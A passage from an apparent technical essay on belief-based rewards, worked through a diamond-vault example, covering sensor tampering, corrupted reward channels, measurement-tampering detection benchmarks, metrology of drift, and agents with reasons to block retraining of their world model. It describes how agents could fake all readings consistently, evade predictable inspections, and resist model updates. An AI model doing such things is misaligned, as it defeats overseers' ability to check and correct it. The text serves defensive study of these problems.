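Without tampering, all three sensors err together in only one case in 8,000, so tampering now accounts for nearly all the unanimous false reports. Extra sensors make coincidental errors rarer still, but they don't reduce the 1 per cent chance of tampering. The ratio can't exceed 100 with any number of sensors, because the numerator can't exceed 1 and the denominator can't fall below 0.01. With these numbers, three sensors are the best choice. The ratio for a unanimous report rises from 72 with two sensors to 85 with three, then falls to 81 with four because each added sensor may also miss a diamond that is there.

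A negative reading from one sensor can make it more likely that the diamond is there. If four of five sensors report a diamond and one doesn't, the likelihood ratio is about 6,900, compared with 77 if all five report one. This is because the tampering in this example always succeeds on every sensor, so one negative reading rules it out. Real tampering can succeed on some sensors and fail on others, so disagreement between sensors isn't reassuring in general, though the pattern of readings still carries information beyond the number of readings.

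The figure of 1 per cent describes the agent's behaviour, and an agent that gains from tampering will raise it.

| Share of cases without a diamond in which tampering fakes all three readings | Likelihood ratio of three positives | Probability of a diamond, from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6,859 | 99.99% |
| 0.1% | 762 | 99.9% |
| 1% | 85 | 98.8% |
| 10% | 8.6 | 90% |
| 50% | 1.7 | 63% |
| 100% | 0.86 | 46% |

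In the last row, three positive reports are weak evidence *against* the diamond being present, because honest sensors sometimes miss it and faked readings always show it. If the model behind a belief-based reward had learned that readings are faked in 1 per cent of thefts, the reward for three positive reports would be about 0.99. It would stay at 0.99 while the agent learned to fake the readings in half of thefts, although the correct reward would by then be 0.63.

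The designer cannot identify the shared cause from the readings alone. Three yes-or-no sensors have eight possible combinations of readings, whose frequencies give seven independent numbers. The model with local independence has seven unknowns: how often the diamond is there, three rates of correct detection and three rates of false alarm. No numbers are left over to test the assumption. A fourth sensor makes a test possible, because it gives fifteen numbers for nine unknowns. Even then, a bad fit would show only that the sensors have something in common besides the diamond, which could just as easily be a power cut as an agent's tampering.

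### How many corrupted sensors a system can tolerate

Control engineers who study attacks on machinery often put no probability on tampering at all. They assume that an attacker controls at most *k* sensors and can make those sensors read anything. The concern is practical: researchers have shown that an attacker can corrupt the speed measurements of a car's anti-lock brakes so that the driver loses control. Shoukry and Tabuada (2013), in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, describe the machine by two equations,

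*x*(*t* + 1) = *Ax*(*t*) + *Bu*(*t*) and *y*(*t*) = *Cx*(*t*) + *a*(*t*),

where *x* is the hidden state, *u* the control input, *y* the list of sensor readings and *a* the attacker's changes. At most *k* entries of *a* ever differ from zero, always for the same sensors, but the attacker chooses their values freely.

A system is *observable* if its readings over time determine its state. The theorem is that the state can be recovered despite the attack if and only if the system stays observable after any 2*k* sensors are removed.

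The factor of two comes from comparing two explanations of the same readings, each with its own state and its own list of at most *k* corrupted sensors. Together, the lists name at most 2*k* sensors, and the remaining sensors are uncorrupted under both explanations. If the remaining sensors determine the state, both explanations must have the same state. Conversely, suppose two different states remain possible when some set of 2*k* sensors is ignored. An attacker who corrupts half of that set can then produce readings that fit both states, and nobody can tell which half the attacker corrupted.

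A majority of untampered sensors isn't always enough to recover the true state. Suppose the diamond sits on a cart that rolls along a track at constant speed, and the state consists of the cart's position and speed. Two readings from a position sensor determine both, but a speed sensor never determines the position. Suppose also that the cart has two sensors of each kind, and the attacker adds ten metres to every reading from one position sensor. The other three sensors are untampered, but the speed readings fit either position, so the designer can't tell which position sensor is correct. Without the two position sensors the system isn't observable, so it fails the condition for *k* = 1. Three position sensors would meet it. No arrangement works once the attacker controls half the sensors or more, as Shoukry and Tabuada point out.

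*Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) connects this condition to coding theory, where the same factor of two appears. A code can correct *k* wrong symbols only if any two valid messages differ in at least 2*k* + 1 places.

Detecting an attack requires less sensor redundancy than correcting it. If the system stays observable after the loss of any *k* sensors, an attack on *k* sensors cannot make the full set of readings consistent with a different state, because the untouched sensors' readings would conflict with that state. Three sensors that each determine the state can therefore expose tampering with two of them, but they allow the true state to be recovered only if at most one is corrupted. A designer who withholds the reward whenever the readings conflict needs only the weaker condition for detection. An agent that corrupts all three sensors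 can still avoid detection by making their readings agree on a false state.

These guarantees assume a linear system without noise, correct matrices *A* and *C*, and a known upper limit on *k*. Checking the condition can also be laborious, since with 20 sensors and *k* = 5 the designer would have to test 184,756 subsets. The limit on *k* is the hardest assumption to justify for an agent in the vault, because one program that can reach every sensor's files could corrupt them all at once.

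### Corrupt rewards and decoupled feedback

A result from reinforcement learning follows the same counting rule. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) adds a *corruption function* to the Markov decision process. For each state, this function turns the true reward into the reward the agent observes. In one of the paper's examples, a household robot shorts out its reward sensor by standing in the shower and always gets the maximum reading there, so the corruption function for that state turns every true reward into 1.

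They measure failure by *regret*, which is how much less true reward an agent gets than one that knew the environment from the start. Their first theorem is an impossibility result: if any true reward function and any corruption function are possible, every policy has a worst-case regret at least half as large as the worst policy's. The robot may suspect the reward it gets in the shower, but if it bakes cakes instead, the reward for cakes might be the corrupt one, and nothing it observes can show which is.

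An agent can still perform badly when only a few states are corrupt. Everitt and colleagues assume that at most *q* states are corrupt, that the agent can move freely and never gets trapped, and that high true rewards are common. They compare an ordinary reinforcement learning agent with a Bayesian agent that uses the observed reward only as evidence about the true one. For some classes of environments that meet these assumptions, both agents have an average regret of 1 − 1/|*S*| per step, where |*S*| is the number of states and 1 is the largest possible reward. With 100 states, the average regret is 0.99 per step.

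This limits what the evidential reading of reward can achieve. De Font-Reaulx's rational agent avoids wireheading because it recognises manufactured evidence. The Bayesian agent here also treats observed reward as evidence of true reward, but it has no way to learn which states are corrupt. It therefore prefers whichever observed reward seems the best sign of a high true reward, and a corrupt state may produce that observed reward.

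An ordinary agent can observe a state's reward only while it is in that state, so it has no independent way to check a high reward reported in a corrupt state. With *decoupled feedback*, an agent in one state can also learn about the reward of another. For instance, an agent in the kitchen could ask a person there whether standing in the shower is useful.

The smallest example has two states, rewards of 0 or 1, and at most one corrupt state. Suppose both states give the agent the same report, that the first state is worth 0 and the second is worth 1. If the report were false, both states would have to be corrupt, so the agent can conclude that it is true. An ordinary agent learns about each state only from that state. Given the same two values, it can rule out only one of the four possibilities, that the first state is worth 1 and the second is worth 0, because that would require both states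 to be corrupt.

The Bayesian agent's average regret falls to zero if it can observe each state's reward either from at least one state known to be safe or from more than 2*q* states. In the second case, at most *q* of the observing states are corrupt, so the honest ones are always in the majority. Control theory similarly requires honest sensors to outnumber corrupt ones, although the sources in this theorem are the states from which the agent observes rewards.

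Everitt and colleagues think that careful human evaluations can meet the condition, since a person can judge any situation while the agent is back in the laboratory. Stories about what people value can also meet it, because an agent can hear them in many places. Watching how a person behaves is a borderline case. The agent mostly learns about states close to the current one, so if it misperceives people's actions in one state, it may have no other state from which to correct the mistake. They recommend combining several kinds of evidence.

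A proposed fallback for agents that can't cross-check is *quantilising*, which means picking at random among the states whose observed reward exceeds some threshold. If only a few states are corrupt, the agent is unlikely to pick one of them. The experiment used a small grid with several good tiles, each truly worth 0.9, and one corrupt tile that showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, averaged an observed reward of 0.92 but a true reward of 0.01. Quantilising agents observed about the same reward and collected between 0.67 and 0.77 of true reward, with wide variation between runs. This works because good tiles outnumber corrupt ones, and an agent that can make new corrupt states would change that proportion.

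### The measurement tampering benchmarks of 2023

None of these theorems uses the knowledge inside a trained model. A network that accurately predicts three faked readings may also represent internally that they are faked, which was the hope behind *Eliciting latent knowledge*. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduced four text datasets to test whether a detector could use that knowledge. Each example has several yes-or-no measurements and a true outcome, which the detector never sees in training. The measurements always match the outcome in the *trusted set*, but not always in the larger and harder *untrusted set*.

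| Dataset | Outcome | Measurements | Trusted examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | A diamond object is still in a Python list after a "protector" and a "robber" have run their code | The list's highest shine, its highest hardness, and whether its printed form contains "Diamond" | Programs built from simple actions that never fool the measurements |
| Generated stories | An AI in a story really meets its profit target | What an auditor would find on the bank's website, by telephone and in the transaction records | Stories in very simple English, from a narrower range of prompts |
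| Text properties | A text meets a stated condition | Whether a revised version of the text has each of three properties | Revisions without changes that imitate those properties |
| Function correctness | A function does what its description asks | Whether it passes each of 5 to 10 tests | Functions of four lines or fewer |

When all the measurements are positive, the example is a *real positive* if the outcome occurred and a *fake positive* if it didn't. In one fake positive from the vault dataset, the robber removes the diamond but leaves a rock that is just as hard. The protector has also replaced the code that reports shine and the code that prints the contents, so all three measurements wrongly indicate a diamond, each for a different reason.

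A detector's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen real positive above a randomly chosen fake one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. This measure is a form of AUROC and needs no cut-off between "real" and "fake". Roger and colleagues also trained detectors on the true outcomes to provide a ceiling for comparison.

They first trained a language model to predict the measurements. Most of their techniques then add a *probe*, a simple linear classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input. The techniques differ in how they train the probe without true labels.

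*Probing for evidence of tampering* trains a probe to tell trusted examples from untrusted ones in which some measurements are positive and others negative. In the vault, such a conflict usually means that tampering only partly succeeded, and the hope is that the probe will also recognise tampering that fully succeeded. *Dirtiness probing* trains a probe to tell trusted positives from untrusted ones, and relies on fake positives looking stranger than real ones. *Probing after concept erasure* removes from the activations the direction that best separates examples with all measurements positive from the rest. It then trains a probe on the trusted set, so the probe has to find another feature, perhaps the diamond's presence.

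*Exclusion fine-tuning* adjusts the whole model. It keeps training the model to predict each measurement but stops training the combined prediction, "all the measurements are positive", on untrusted examples where every measurement is positive. If the model computes whether the diamond is there and uses the answer to predict every measurement, the combined prediction might come to depend on that answer rather than on tampering with individual measurements.

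On the vault data, probing for evidence of tampering scored 0.93 in one analysis, dirtiness probing 0.91 and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89. The result for exclusion fine-tuning doesn't support the reasoning behind it, because a variant that used only half of the method scored 0.90. Roger and colleagues contradict themselves about these scores, writing in one place that four techniques come close to the ceiling and in another that none does.

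A working detector also needs a cut-off. For each of the two probes, the cut-off came from a pair of bell curves fitted to the scores of the unlabelled positives. The lower curve was taken to represent the fakes, and the cut-off was meant to let 5 per cent of them through. The probes actually let through 3.8 and 3.5 per cent.

On the stories, probing for evidence of tampering was again the best technique, but it scored well below the ceiling, which was nearly perfect. Some of the simple baselines scored below 0.5, which means they tended to rank fakes above real positives. On function correctness, no new technique beat the simplest baselines.

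### Why the vault and the functions gave different results

In the vault data, tampering is almost the only thing that makes the measurements conflict. A diamond is shiny, hard and prints as "Diamond", so a list that is shiny but contains no hard object suggests tampering. By contrast, a faulty function often passes some tests and fails others. For example, a function that should add two numbers but instead doubles the first passes only the tests that use equal numbers. Mixed results therefore show only that the function is wrong, and a probe that learns to recognise them learns nothing specific to tampering.

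The second difference is what the model has to represent. A model predicting three properties of the vault benefits from first working out whether the diamond is still there. A model predicting whether a function passes its tests can check the lines of code that each test runs, without ever representing whether the whole function is correct. In that case, there is no shared variable for exclusion fine-tuning to find. Roger and colleagues present this explanation as plausible but did not verify it inside the network.

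The distinction between reflective and formative indicators, which they don't use, also applies here. The shine reading is a reflective indicator because the diamond causes it. Correct behaviour on a test input is a formative indicator because it is part of what makes a function correct. Passing tests therefore needn't have a single hidden cause, and treating them as effects of one can lead to the wrong model.

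The function task was also harder. The models predicted the vault's measurements with an AUROC of at least 0.93 but reached no more than 0.80 for the functions, even though the model used for the functions was several times larger. Even the detector trained on true outcomes did badly. The experiment can't separate the effect of this difficulty from that of the structural causes.

Roger and colleagues explain that local independence fails in these datasets. They compare their problem with older methods for learning from several views of one object, which often assume that the views are independent once the full hidden state is fixed. A detector for the vault has to identify only a small part of that state, whether the diamond is there. Even when that part is fixed, the readings stay related through everything else in the program. For example, a replacement object may change both the shine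 and the hardness.

Tampering also becomes harder to detect when a model is good at predicting what an overseer would notice. In one version of the stories dataset, the text stated whether the auditor would find conflicting results or signs of interference, and probing for evidence of tampering failed. The probe could learn whether the overseer would find evidence rather than whether there was any tampering, which is the same kind of mistake a reporter makes when it simulates a human observer. Training the whole model from scratch to recognise evidence of tampering raised the score to between 0.90 and 0.95 for some variants.

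The companion post *benchmarks for measurement tampering detection* calls the probe likely to be useful in practice but not robust. It also raises the problem of tampering by other people. If the agent stops a thief from fooling the cameras, there was still a real chance of conflicting footage, just as there is when the agent itself tampers. A detector that responds to that chance would penalise the agent for protecting the sensors.

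### Later detectors

A follow-up by the same team, *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*, treats the task as one case of training a strong model on labels from a weaker one. It argues that methods are more likely to succeed at tampering detection than at the general problem, because detection has extra structure to exploit, such as several measurements of one outcome.

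Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) tried to do without part of that structure in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*. Their method, ACE, trains two classifiers that must both fit the trusted labels. It also finds the unlabelled examples on which the two disagree most and trains them to disagree more. In the vault, one classifier should learn to track the measurements and the other the diamond. ACE doesn't use the untrusted measurements, so it could in principle detect an agent whose attempts at tampering never fail halfway and never leave conflicting measurements.

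ACE came within one percentage point of probing for evidence of tampering on the vault data. On the stories it beat the simple baselines clearly but did worse than the probe. The probe itself scored higher than in 2023:

| Dataset | Probing for evidence of tampering, as first reported | The same technique in the 2025 experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | 0.95 | 0.985 |
| Generated stories | 0.86 | 0.961 |

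Daniels and colleagues suspect that the rise comes from small differences in how the measurement-predicting model was initialised and trained, and they caution against comparing the two columns directly. A technique from 2023 largely solves the vault and story benchmarks. The experiments did not include text properties or function correctness.

ACE also requires the designer to assume how common tampering is, by setting a lower limit on the share of unlabelled examples where the two classifiers should disagree. In the tampering experiments the limit was 10 per cent, close to the actual share of fakes. In tests on other data, ACE did badly when the true share was below the limit, because it then forces the classifiers to disagree about examples where they should agree. The same problem would arise if tampering occurred in 1 per cent of cases and the designer set the limit at 10 per cent. The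 classifiers may also settle on a difference unrelated to the intended outcome.

Other detectors look for any unusual process inside a model, without using several measurements. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained models to answer correctly when a prompt named one set of characters and to follow a faulty rule when it named another. They gave the detectors only easy, correctly answered questions before the test. The version that could also use unlabelled test data averaged 0.94 on one model and 0.79 on another. No detector worked across all models and tasks.

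In an earlier version of Johnston and colleagues' data, every normal prompt used the name "Alice" and every faulty one used "Bob", so a detector could succeed by recognising the name. When they used more names and held some back for the test, detection became harder on almost every dataset. A detector that scores well on staged tampering may likewise be recognising an accidental feature of how the tampering was staged.

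*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) measures how far a model's behaviour on a new input depends on what it learned from trusted data. This method scored above 0.98 across several types of language-model *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a model and switches on with a chosen trigger. It also works against attacks that disguise the model's internal activations, which defeat methods based on those activations. This is progress on a related problem, but a backdoor need not produce several measurements that agree, and a model can have one without representing any outcome like the diamond's location.

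The 2023 datasets were fixed, and no agent was learning to evade the detector. An agent that loses reward whenever the readings conflict will tend to avoid partial tampering, leaving fewer of the examples that the best probe learns from. Roger and colleagues suggest two ways to replace them. People could stage partial tampering themselves, even where they couldn't fool every sensor. Or the designer could train a copy of the agent with a weaker penalty for conflicting readings and let it tamper in an environment where this does little harm.

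## Calibration, drift and changes in the model that reads the sensors

The third premise of the argument for belief-based rewards is that the relations between the world, the sensors, the model and the readout stay stable. The same concern applies to ordinary laboratory instruments, since a scale that was accurate last year may be wrong today. Metrology, the science of measurement, has exact terms and routine procedures for handling such changes.

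The standard terms come from the International Vocabulary of Metrology, by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM). They concern laboratory instruments, so applying them to a reward function extends their use. According to JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026), a workshop held by one of the committee's working groups concluded that metrologists and AI researchers need a shared terminology.

### Calibration against a known value

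Suppose a technician puts weights of 0, 10 and 20 grams on the scale under the diamond's pedestal, and it reads 2, 13 and 24. *Calibration*, as JCGM (2012) defines it, has two steps. The first establishes how the readings relate to the known values:

reading = 2 + 1.1 × mass.

The second uses that relation to turn later readings into results:

mass = (reading − 2) / 1.1.

If the scale reads 13 with the diamond on it, the diamond weighs 10 grams. A full calibration also includes the uncertainty in the known values and the readings.

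Calibrating a scale doesn't change it, but *adjustment* does, for example when the technician turns a screw until the empty scale reads zero. JCGM warns that people often mistakenly call adjustment "self-calibration", and adds that an adjusted instrument usually needs a new calibration. Retraining a world model also changes an instrument, so the designer should recalibrate the reward each time.

Machine-learning researchers use "calibrated" differently from metrologists. They usually mean that a model's probabilities match frequencies, so that events it gives a 70 per cent chance happen 70 per cent of the time. The picture model described earlier could be calibrated in this sense for its own variable, the view in front of the lens, even if its probabilities were unreliable as evidence about the diamond. To calibrate a reward in the metrological sense, the designer needs cases in which somebody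 knows by other means where the diamond is.

The known values come from *measurement standards*, objects or systems that embody a quantity with a stated value and uncertainty. One of JCGM's examples is a one-kilogram mass with a standard uncertainty of 3 micrograms. An organisation sets aside a *reference standard* to calibrate its other standards, and routinely uses a *working standard* on its instruments. A result has *traceability* if a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations, each of which adds uncertainty, connects it to a reference.

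A traceability chain for the vault might begin with a gemmologist who examines the stone and is wrong in 1 per cent of cases. The people who label the training footage disagree with the gemmologist in 3 per cent, and the readout disagrees with the labellers in 5 per cent. If all three rates apply to the same set of cases, the readout is wrong about the diamond in at most 9 per cent of them. But if the labellers only look at the camera's pictures, the chain leads back to the camera rather than the diamond. JCGM also cautions that traceability doesn't guarantee that the uncertainty is small enough for a given purpose or that nobody has made a mistake.

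JCGM defines "measurement" as applying only to quantities. The number of diamonds in the vault is a quantity, because counting qualifies as measurement. Whether a stone is diamond or glass is a *nominal property*, which has no magnitude. The draft fourth edition of the vocabulary, ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), adds a chapter on nominal properties with its own entries for calibration and traceability. The designer needs cases with known answers for both quantities and nominal properties.

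### Why readings alone cannot show drift

*Instrumental drift* is a gradual change in an instrument's readings caused by changes in the instrument's own properties. JCGM's definition excludes changes in the quantity being measured and in any recognised *influence quantity*, which is something that alters how the reading relates to the measured quantity without affecting that quantity itself. For example, a micrometer's temperature is an influence quantity when someone uses the micrometer to measure a rod. A vault camera whose lens slowly yellows has drifted. Putting a photograph in front of the lens makes the camera's pictures even less useful, but it isn't drift if the designer already recognises lens coverings as an influence.

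Suppose the camera used to show a diamond on 90 per cent of mornings and now shows one on 81 per cent. The diamond may have become less safe, or it may still be there on 90 per cent of mornings while the camera misses it one time in ten (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81). If the nights are independent, any sequence of pictures is equally probable under both explanations, so we cannot tell from the pictures which is right. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, describe the same ambiguity in automated laboratories, where a changed signal can come from the specimen, drift in the apparatus or an artefact of the measurement.

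The technician can settle the question by putting a real diamond on the pedestal 100 times. A working camera will show it every time, and the failing camera will miss it about ten times. Laboratories call an object they measure repeatedly in this way a *check standard*.

A *control chart* plots the check standard's readings over time, between limits calculated from past readings. Suppose a 10-gram check weight has read 13.0 grams on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The limits are commonly three standard deviations from the average, which here means 12.7 and 13.3 grams. If a stable scale's errors follow a bell curve, only about three readings in a thousand fall outside the limits. If the scale's zero drifts up by 0.02 grams a day, the average reading reaches the upper limit after 15 days. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) handbook applies the same idea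 to the spread of repeated readings. According to NIST's *Monitoring short-term precision*, a point beyond the limit probably means that the process is no longer under statistical control.

After an alarm, the laboratory still has to find out what changed. NIST's *How are bias and variability controlled?* lists damage to the reference standards, damage to the check standard and a change of procedure as possible causes of a lasting shift. Using several check standards helps narrow down the cause, because a chipped weight changes only its own readings, while a drifting scale changes them all. For instruments with a straight calibration line, like the scale here, NIST's *Drift* recommends at least three check standards. It also notes that drift rarely continues for long at the same rate and in the same direction, so instead of extrapolating it, laboratories record the largest change likely within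 a set period and plan adjustments to match.

### Measurement invariance and the taped lens

Psychometricians study the same kind of stability, usually across groups of people. *Measurement invariance* is the condition that an indicator relates to its construct in the same way across groups, times or settings. For one indicator, the relation is

*x* = *τ* + *λη* + *e*.

This is the earlier reflective model with an intercept added and the construct written as *η*. The loading *λ* is how much the reading *x* rises, on average, when the construct rises by one unit. The intercept *τ* is the average reading when the construct is zero, and *e* is random error. The scale under the pedestal has *τ* = 2 and *λ* = 1.1.

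Invariance has levels, and each includes the weaker ones. *Configural invariance* requires the same indicators to depend on the same constructs in both settings. *Metric invariance* also requires the same loadings, so that a one-unit difference in the construct makes the same difference to the reading in both settings. *Scalar invariance* requires the same intercepts as well. Without it, an investigator can't compare average readings between settings, because a higher intercept alone could raise the average.

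For the camera, let *η* be 1 when the diamond is in the vault and 0 when it is gone, and let *x* be 1 when the picture shows a diamond and 0 when it doesn't. With a clear lens, *τ* is 0 and *λ* is 1. A photograph of the diamond over the lens makes the picture show a diamond whether or not the real one is there, so *λ* falls to 0 and *τ* rises to 1.

| Change | Intercept *τ* | Loading *λ* | What is no longer the same |
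|---|---|---|---|
| The scale's zero rises by one gram | 2 → 3 | 1.1 | Intercept |
| The scale's spring weakens | 2 | 1.1 → 1.2 | Loading |
| A film over the lens makes an empty pedestal look full nine times in ten | 0 → 0.9 | 1 → 0.1 | Loading and intercept |
| A photograph covers the lens | 0 → 1 | 1 → 0 | Structure, loading and intercept |

A designer who knows the new values of *τ* and *λ* can undo the first two changes by computing (*x* − *τ*)/*λ*. With the film, the same formula can only estimate how often the diamond is there over many nights, and it multiplies the random error of that estimate by ten. With the photograph, the formula would divide by zero. Recalibration can therefore correct a drifting offset or sensitivity, but it cannot recover information about the diamond from a taped camera's readings, so the designer has to clear the lens or use another sensor.

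Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that AI research needs measurements with known invariance and calibration. One obstacle is that reliability usually means that repeated measurements agree as long as the thing measured stays the same, but an AI system can change internally in ways nobody directly observes. Perrier discusses AI systems as the things researchers measure. In a belief-based reward, part of the AI system is the measuring instrument, so an internal change can alter the measurement even when the world and the sensors stay the same.

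### Drift in the sensor, the world model and the readout

A belief-based reward depends on a sensor, a world model and a readout, any of which can change while the others stay fixed. Xu and colleagues note that a single reward number mixes different kinds of failure in an automated experiment, so it can't show which part needs repair. A designer therefore has to test the sensor, world model and readout separately.

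| What drifts | Example in the vault | A check that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | The lens yellows | Film a known diamond again and compare the new pictures with the old ones |
| World model | Retraining changes how the model encodes the diamond's location | Run stored histories through the model and compare the belief states |
| Readout | An update uses labels from people who have become less careful | Run stored belief states through the readout and compare the rewards |

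The checks detect different problems. A frozen world model and readout will always give the same stored footage the same reward, even if the lens has yellowed since the recording, so rescoring that footage can't reveal the change in the lens.

The least familiar case is drift in the world model. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, a model is 90 per cent confident that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2, and represents this as the vector (0.9, 0.1). Another model has the same confidence but lists the states in the opposite order, so its vector is (0.1, 0.9). If retraining turns the first model into the second and the readout stays the same, the reward encourages the opposite behaviour even though the world has not changed.

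In the vault, let state 1 be "the diamond is there" and let the readout return the first entry of the belief state. Before retraining, with a model that understands the photograph, guarding earns 0.9 on average and taping earns 0.5. After retraining swaps the entries, guarding earns 0.1, taping still earns 0.5, and carrying the diamond out of the vault in plain view earns 1. The model can still predict future pictures exactly as accurately as before, because the part that turns belief states into predictions can swap the entries back. The designer would then see no sign of the problem in the prediction errors.

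If the new model encodes the same information in a different arrangement, the designer can sometimes repair the readout. Suppose every old belief vector *b* becomes *Mb*, where *M* is an invertible matrix, and the readout computes the weighted sum *wᵀb*. The repaired weights are

*w*′ᵀ = *wᵀM*⁻¹,

because *w*′ᵀ*Mb* = *wᵀb*. In the example, *M* swaps the two entries, and the weights change from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The designer can estimate *M* by running the same stored histories through both models. The repair carries over any mistakes in the old readout. It also fails if the new model has stopped tracking the diamond, or if the two encodings differ in situations that the stored histories don't include.

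Freezing the world model would avoid the problem, but a frozen model can't learn that the lens has yellowed, so it will keep inferring that a diamond was stolen when the camera has only failed to detect it. The designer has to choose between a frozen model that may become inaccurate as the sensors change and an updated model that may no longer match its readout.

### Which agents have reason to protect their world model

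An agent that plans ahead might have an incentive to prevent outside changes to the model that reads its sensors. Everitt and colleagues analyse an agent whose reward depends on its belief state, so that replacing its model can replace its objective. They call the resulting conflict between present and future objectives *time-inconsistency*, and show that its effect depends on what the agent assumes about its later decisions.

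The vault example can be extended with an earlier step, at which the agent either blocks the retraining or allows it. If the agent allows it, the swap gives taping the lens a higher reward than guarding, so the agent will tape the lens at the next step. Under the agent's current model and readout, guarding is worth 0.9 and taping 0.5.

An agent that takes account of this change, which Everitt and colleagues call *TI-considering*, predicts that it will guard if it blocks the retraining and tape if it doesn't. Blocking is therefore worth 0.4 to it. The corresponding path in the causal diagram is

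*A*₁ → Θ₂ → *A*₂ → *B*₃ → *R*₃.

The agent's first action affects its later predictive model, which affects the action chosen with that model, which in turn affects a belief state and a reward that the agent computes with its present model. According to Claim 8, such an agent may have an instrumental goal to preserve its predictive model. The agent could also preserve its objective by ensuring that any retraining comes with a matching change to the readout. The designer wants that change too, but an agent that blocks retraining instead may also block an update that the designer needs.

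A *TI-ignoring* agent plans as though it will choose its later actions with its present model. It predicts that it will guard whether or not the retraining happens, so it expects 0.9 in both cases and gains nothing by interfering. According to Claim 9, such an agent has no instrumental goal to influence its predictive model. The designer must also build it to assume that it won't later learn about the world from a new model, because otherwise it could want to shape the new model for that reason.

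Both claims assume that the predictive model is *private*, meaning that the model and its belief states affect the world only through the actions the agent chooses. The assumption would fail if the vault's security firm could see the model's output and sent extra guards whenever the probability of a diamond fell below 0.5. Even a TI-ignoring agent could then make the diamond safer by altering the model to give low probabilities.

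The claims also assume a fixed reward function, but a designer who recalibrates the readout after each retraining changes that function each time. Everitt and colleagues address this by combining designs. If an agent evaluates the future using both its current reward function and its current model, it has no reason to resist changes to either.

They conclude from Claim 9 that, since the agent doesn't tamper with its model, the relation between states and belief states is stable and a reward function could in principle interpret the beliefs. But they also list further training as a cause of changes in the model, so the absence of tampering does not guarantee that the relation is stable. An agent that doesn't mind retraining will not interfere with it, but it will also let a harmful swap go ahead and then pursue the opposite of the designer's goal.

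### Drift from wear and drift from optimisation

Metrology's procedures work well against wear because wear doesn't depend on how the reading is used. A lens yellows regardless of how its pictures affect the reward. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) counts the fact that the physical world isn't strategically trying to deceive anyone as an advantage for automated science. Optimisation, by contrast, favours changes that raise the reward, even if they do so by making the readings misleading.

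Total drift depends on the direction of the changes as much as on their speed. Suppose the relation between the reading and the world changes 100 times, by 0.01 each time. If each change is equally likely to go up or down, the typical total is about 0.1, because most of the changes cancel. If they all go the same way, the total is 1. NIST's observation that drift rarely keeps its rate and direction for long is therefore little reassurance when a training algorithm is pushing in one direction.

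The effect appears in the earlier example, where training on the picture raises the share of episodes with a taped lens. Suppose the designer doesn't record the tape and calculates one intercept and one loading from all the episodes together. In every row the picture shows a diamond whenever one is there, so the loading is 1 − *τ*.

| Share of episodes with a taped lens | Intercept *τ* | Loading *λ* |
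|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| 50% | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| 90% | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 |

A calibration from the start of training is badly wrong by the time the agent tapes over one lens in ten, because the agent now interferes more often, though the camera is the same. A laboratory can use an instrument's history to decide how often to check it, but here the history comes from an agent that has since learned something new. It makes more sense to schedule checks by the amount of training than by the calendar.

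Optimisation can also distort a measurement without affecting the check standards. Wear in a balance will normally affect the weighing of a check weight as well as a diamond. But an agent that can tell the two situations apart may interfere only with the diamond, and the control chart will stay within its limits. The agent doesn't need access to the sensors either. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports that training a network against a readout of its own activations can move them away from those the readout was calibrated on. Errors that were in the model from the beginning can distort the measurement without any drift.

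### What could serve as a reference standard for a reward

Some learned quantities have an obvious physical reference. Xu and colleagues call for calibrating a robot's learned representation of touch in newtons against a force gauge, and for doing so as its sensors wear. No gauge measures helpfulness, and any substitute for one would itself need validation. The diamond falls in between, since an expert can examine it, but not every night.

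Direct inspection is the most convincing reference. If the agent tapes the lens on one night in ten and the diamond is gone on half of those nights, the picture is misleading on 5 per cent of nights. Someone who inspects 59 randomly chosen nights then has a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one misleading picture. If the agent tapes the lens on only one night in fifty, the picture is misleading on 1 per cent of nights, and the same chance takes 299 inspections. Inspecting only the nights with a high reward finds false successes sooner, because the agent has no reason to make a fake that earns nothing.

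These numbers hold only if the agent can't predict the inspections. If it can, it will leave the lens clear on the chosen nights, and the inspector will certify a camera that is misleading on every other night. Inspection also fails when the inspector relies on the same evidence as the camera, as when a good glass replica fools both. For a full evaluation of bias, NIST (2019) recommends getting a check standard's reference value from an outside accredited laboratory. The equivalent for a reward would be an inspector whose tools, records and instructions the agent can't access.

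Delayed outcomes are easier to obtain, because they happen anyway. When the owner sells the diamond at the end of the year, the buyer will test it. But the test gives one result for a whole year of nights, so the designer can't tell from a bad result when the diamond disappeared or which pictures were misleading. The designer may also have retrained the world model several times by then, so the result would calibrate a model that is no longer in use. The agent can also tamper with any outcome within its reach. If it puts the diamond back before the sale, or bribes the buyer, the delayed outcome will agree with the false pictures.

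The designer can instead plant cases with known answers, such as staged thefts. If the agent has put a photograph of the diamond over the lens, a test that uses only real diamonds will pass the camera even though its picture carries no information. The designer therefore also has to test with an empty pedestal, without touching the lens beforehand, because removing the photograph first would calibrate an unobstructed camera.

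Planted cases fail when somebody recognises them. Human analysts in industrial laboratories, for example, may take more care over a sample they know to be a test. A quality-control standard from the standards organisation ASTM defines *double blind submission* as giving an analyst a check sample without revealing that it is one or what its expected value is. A designer would have to hide the same facts from both the agent and the world model, which is harder if the agent prepares the vault each night and can notice that someone else has been there.

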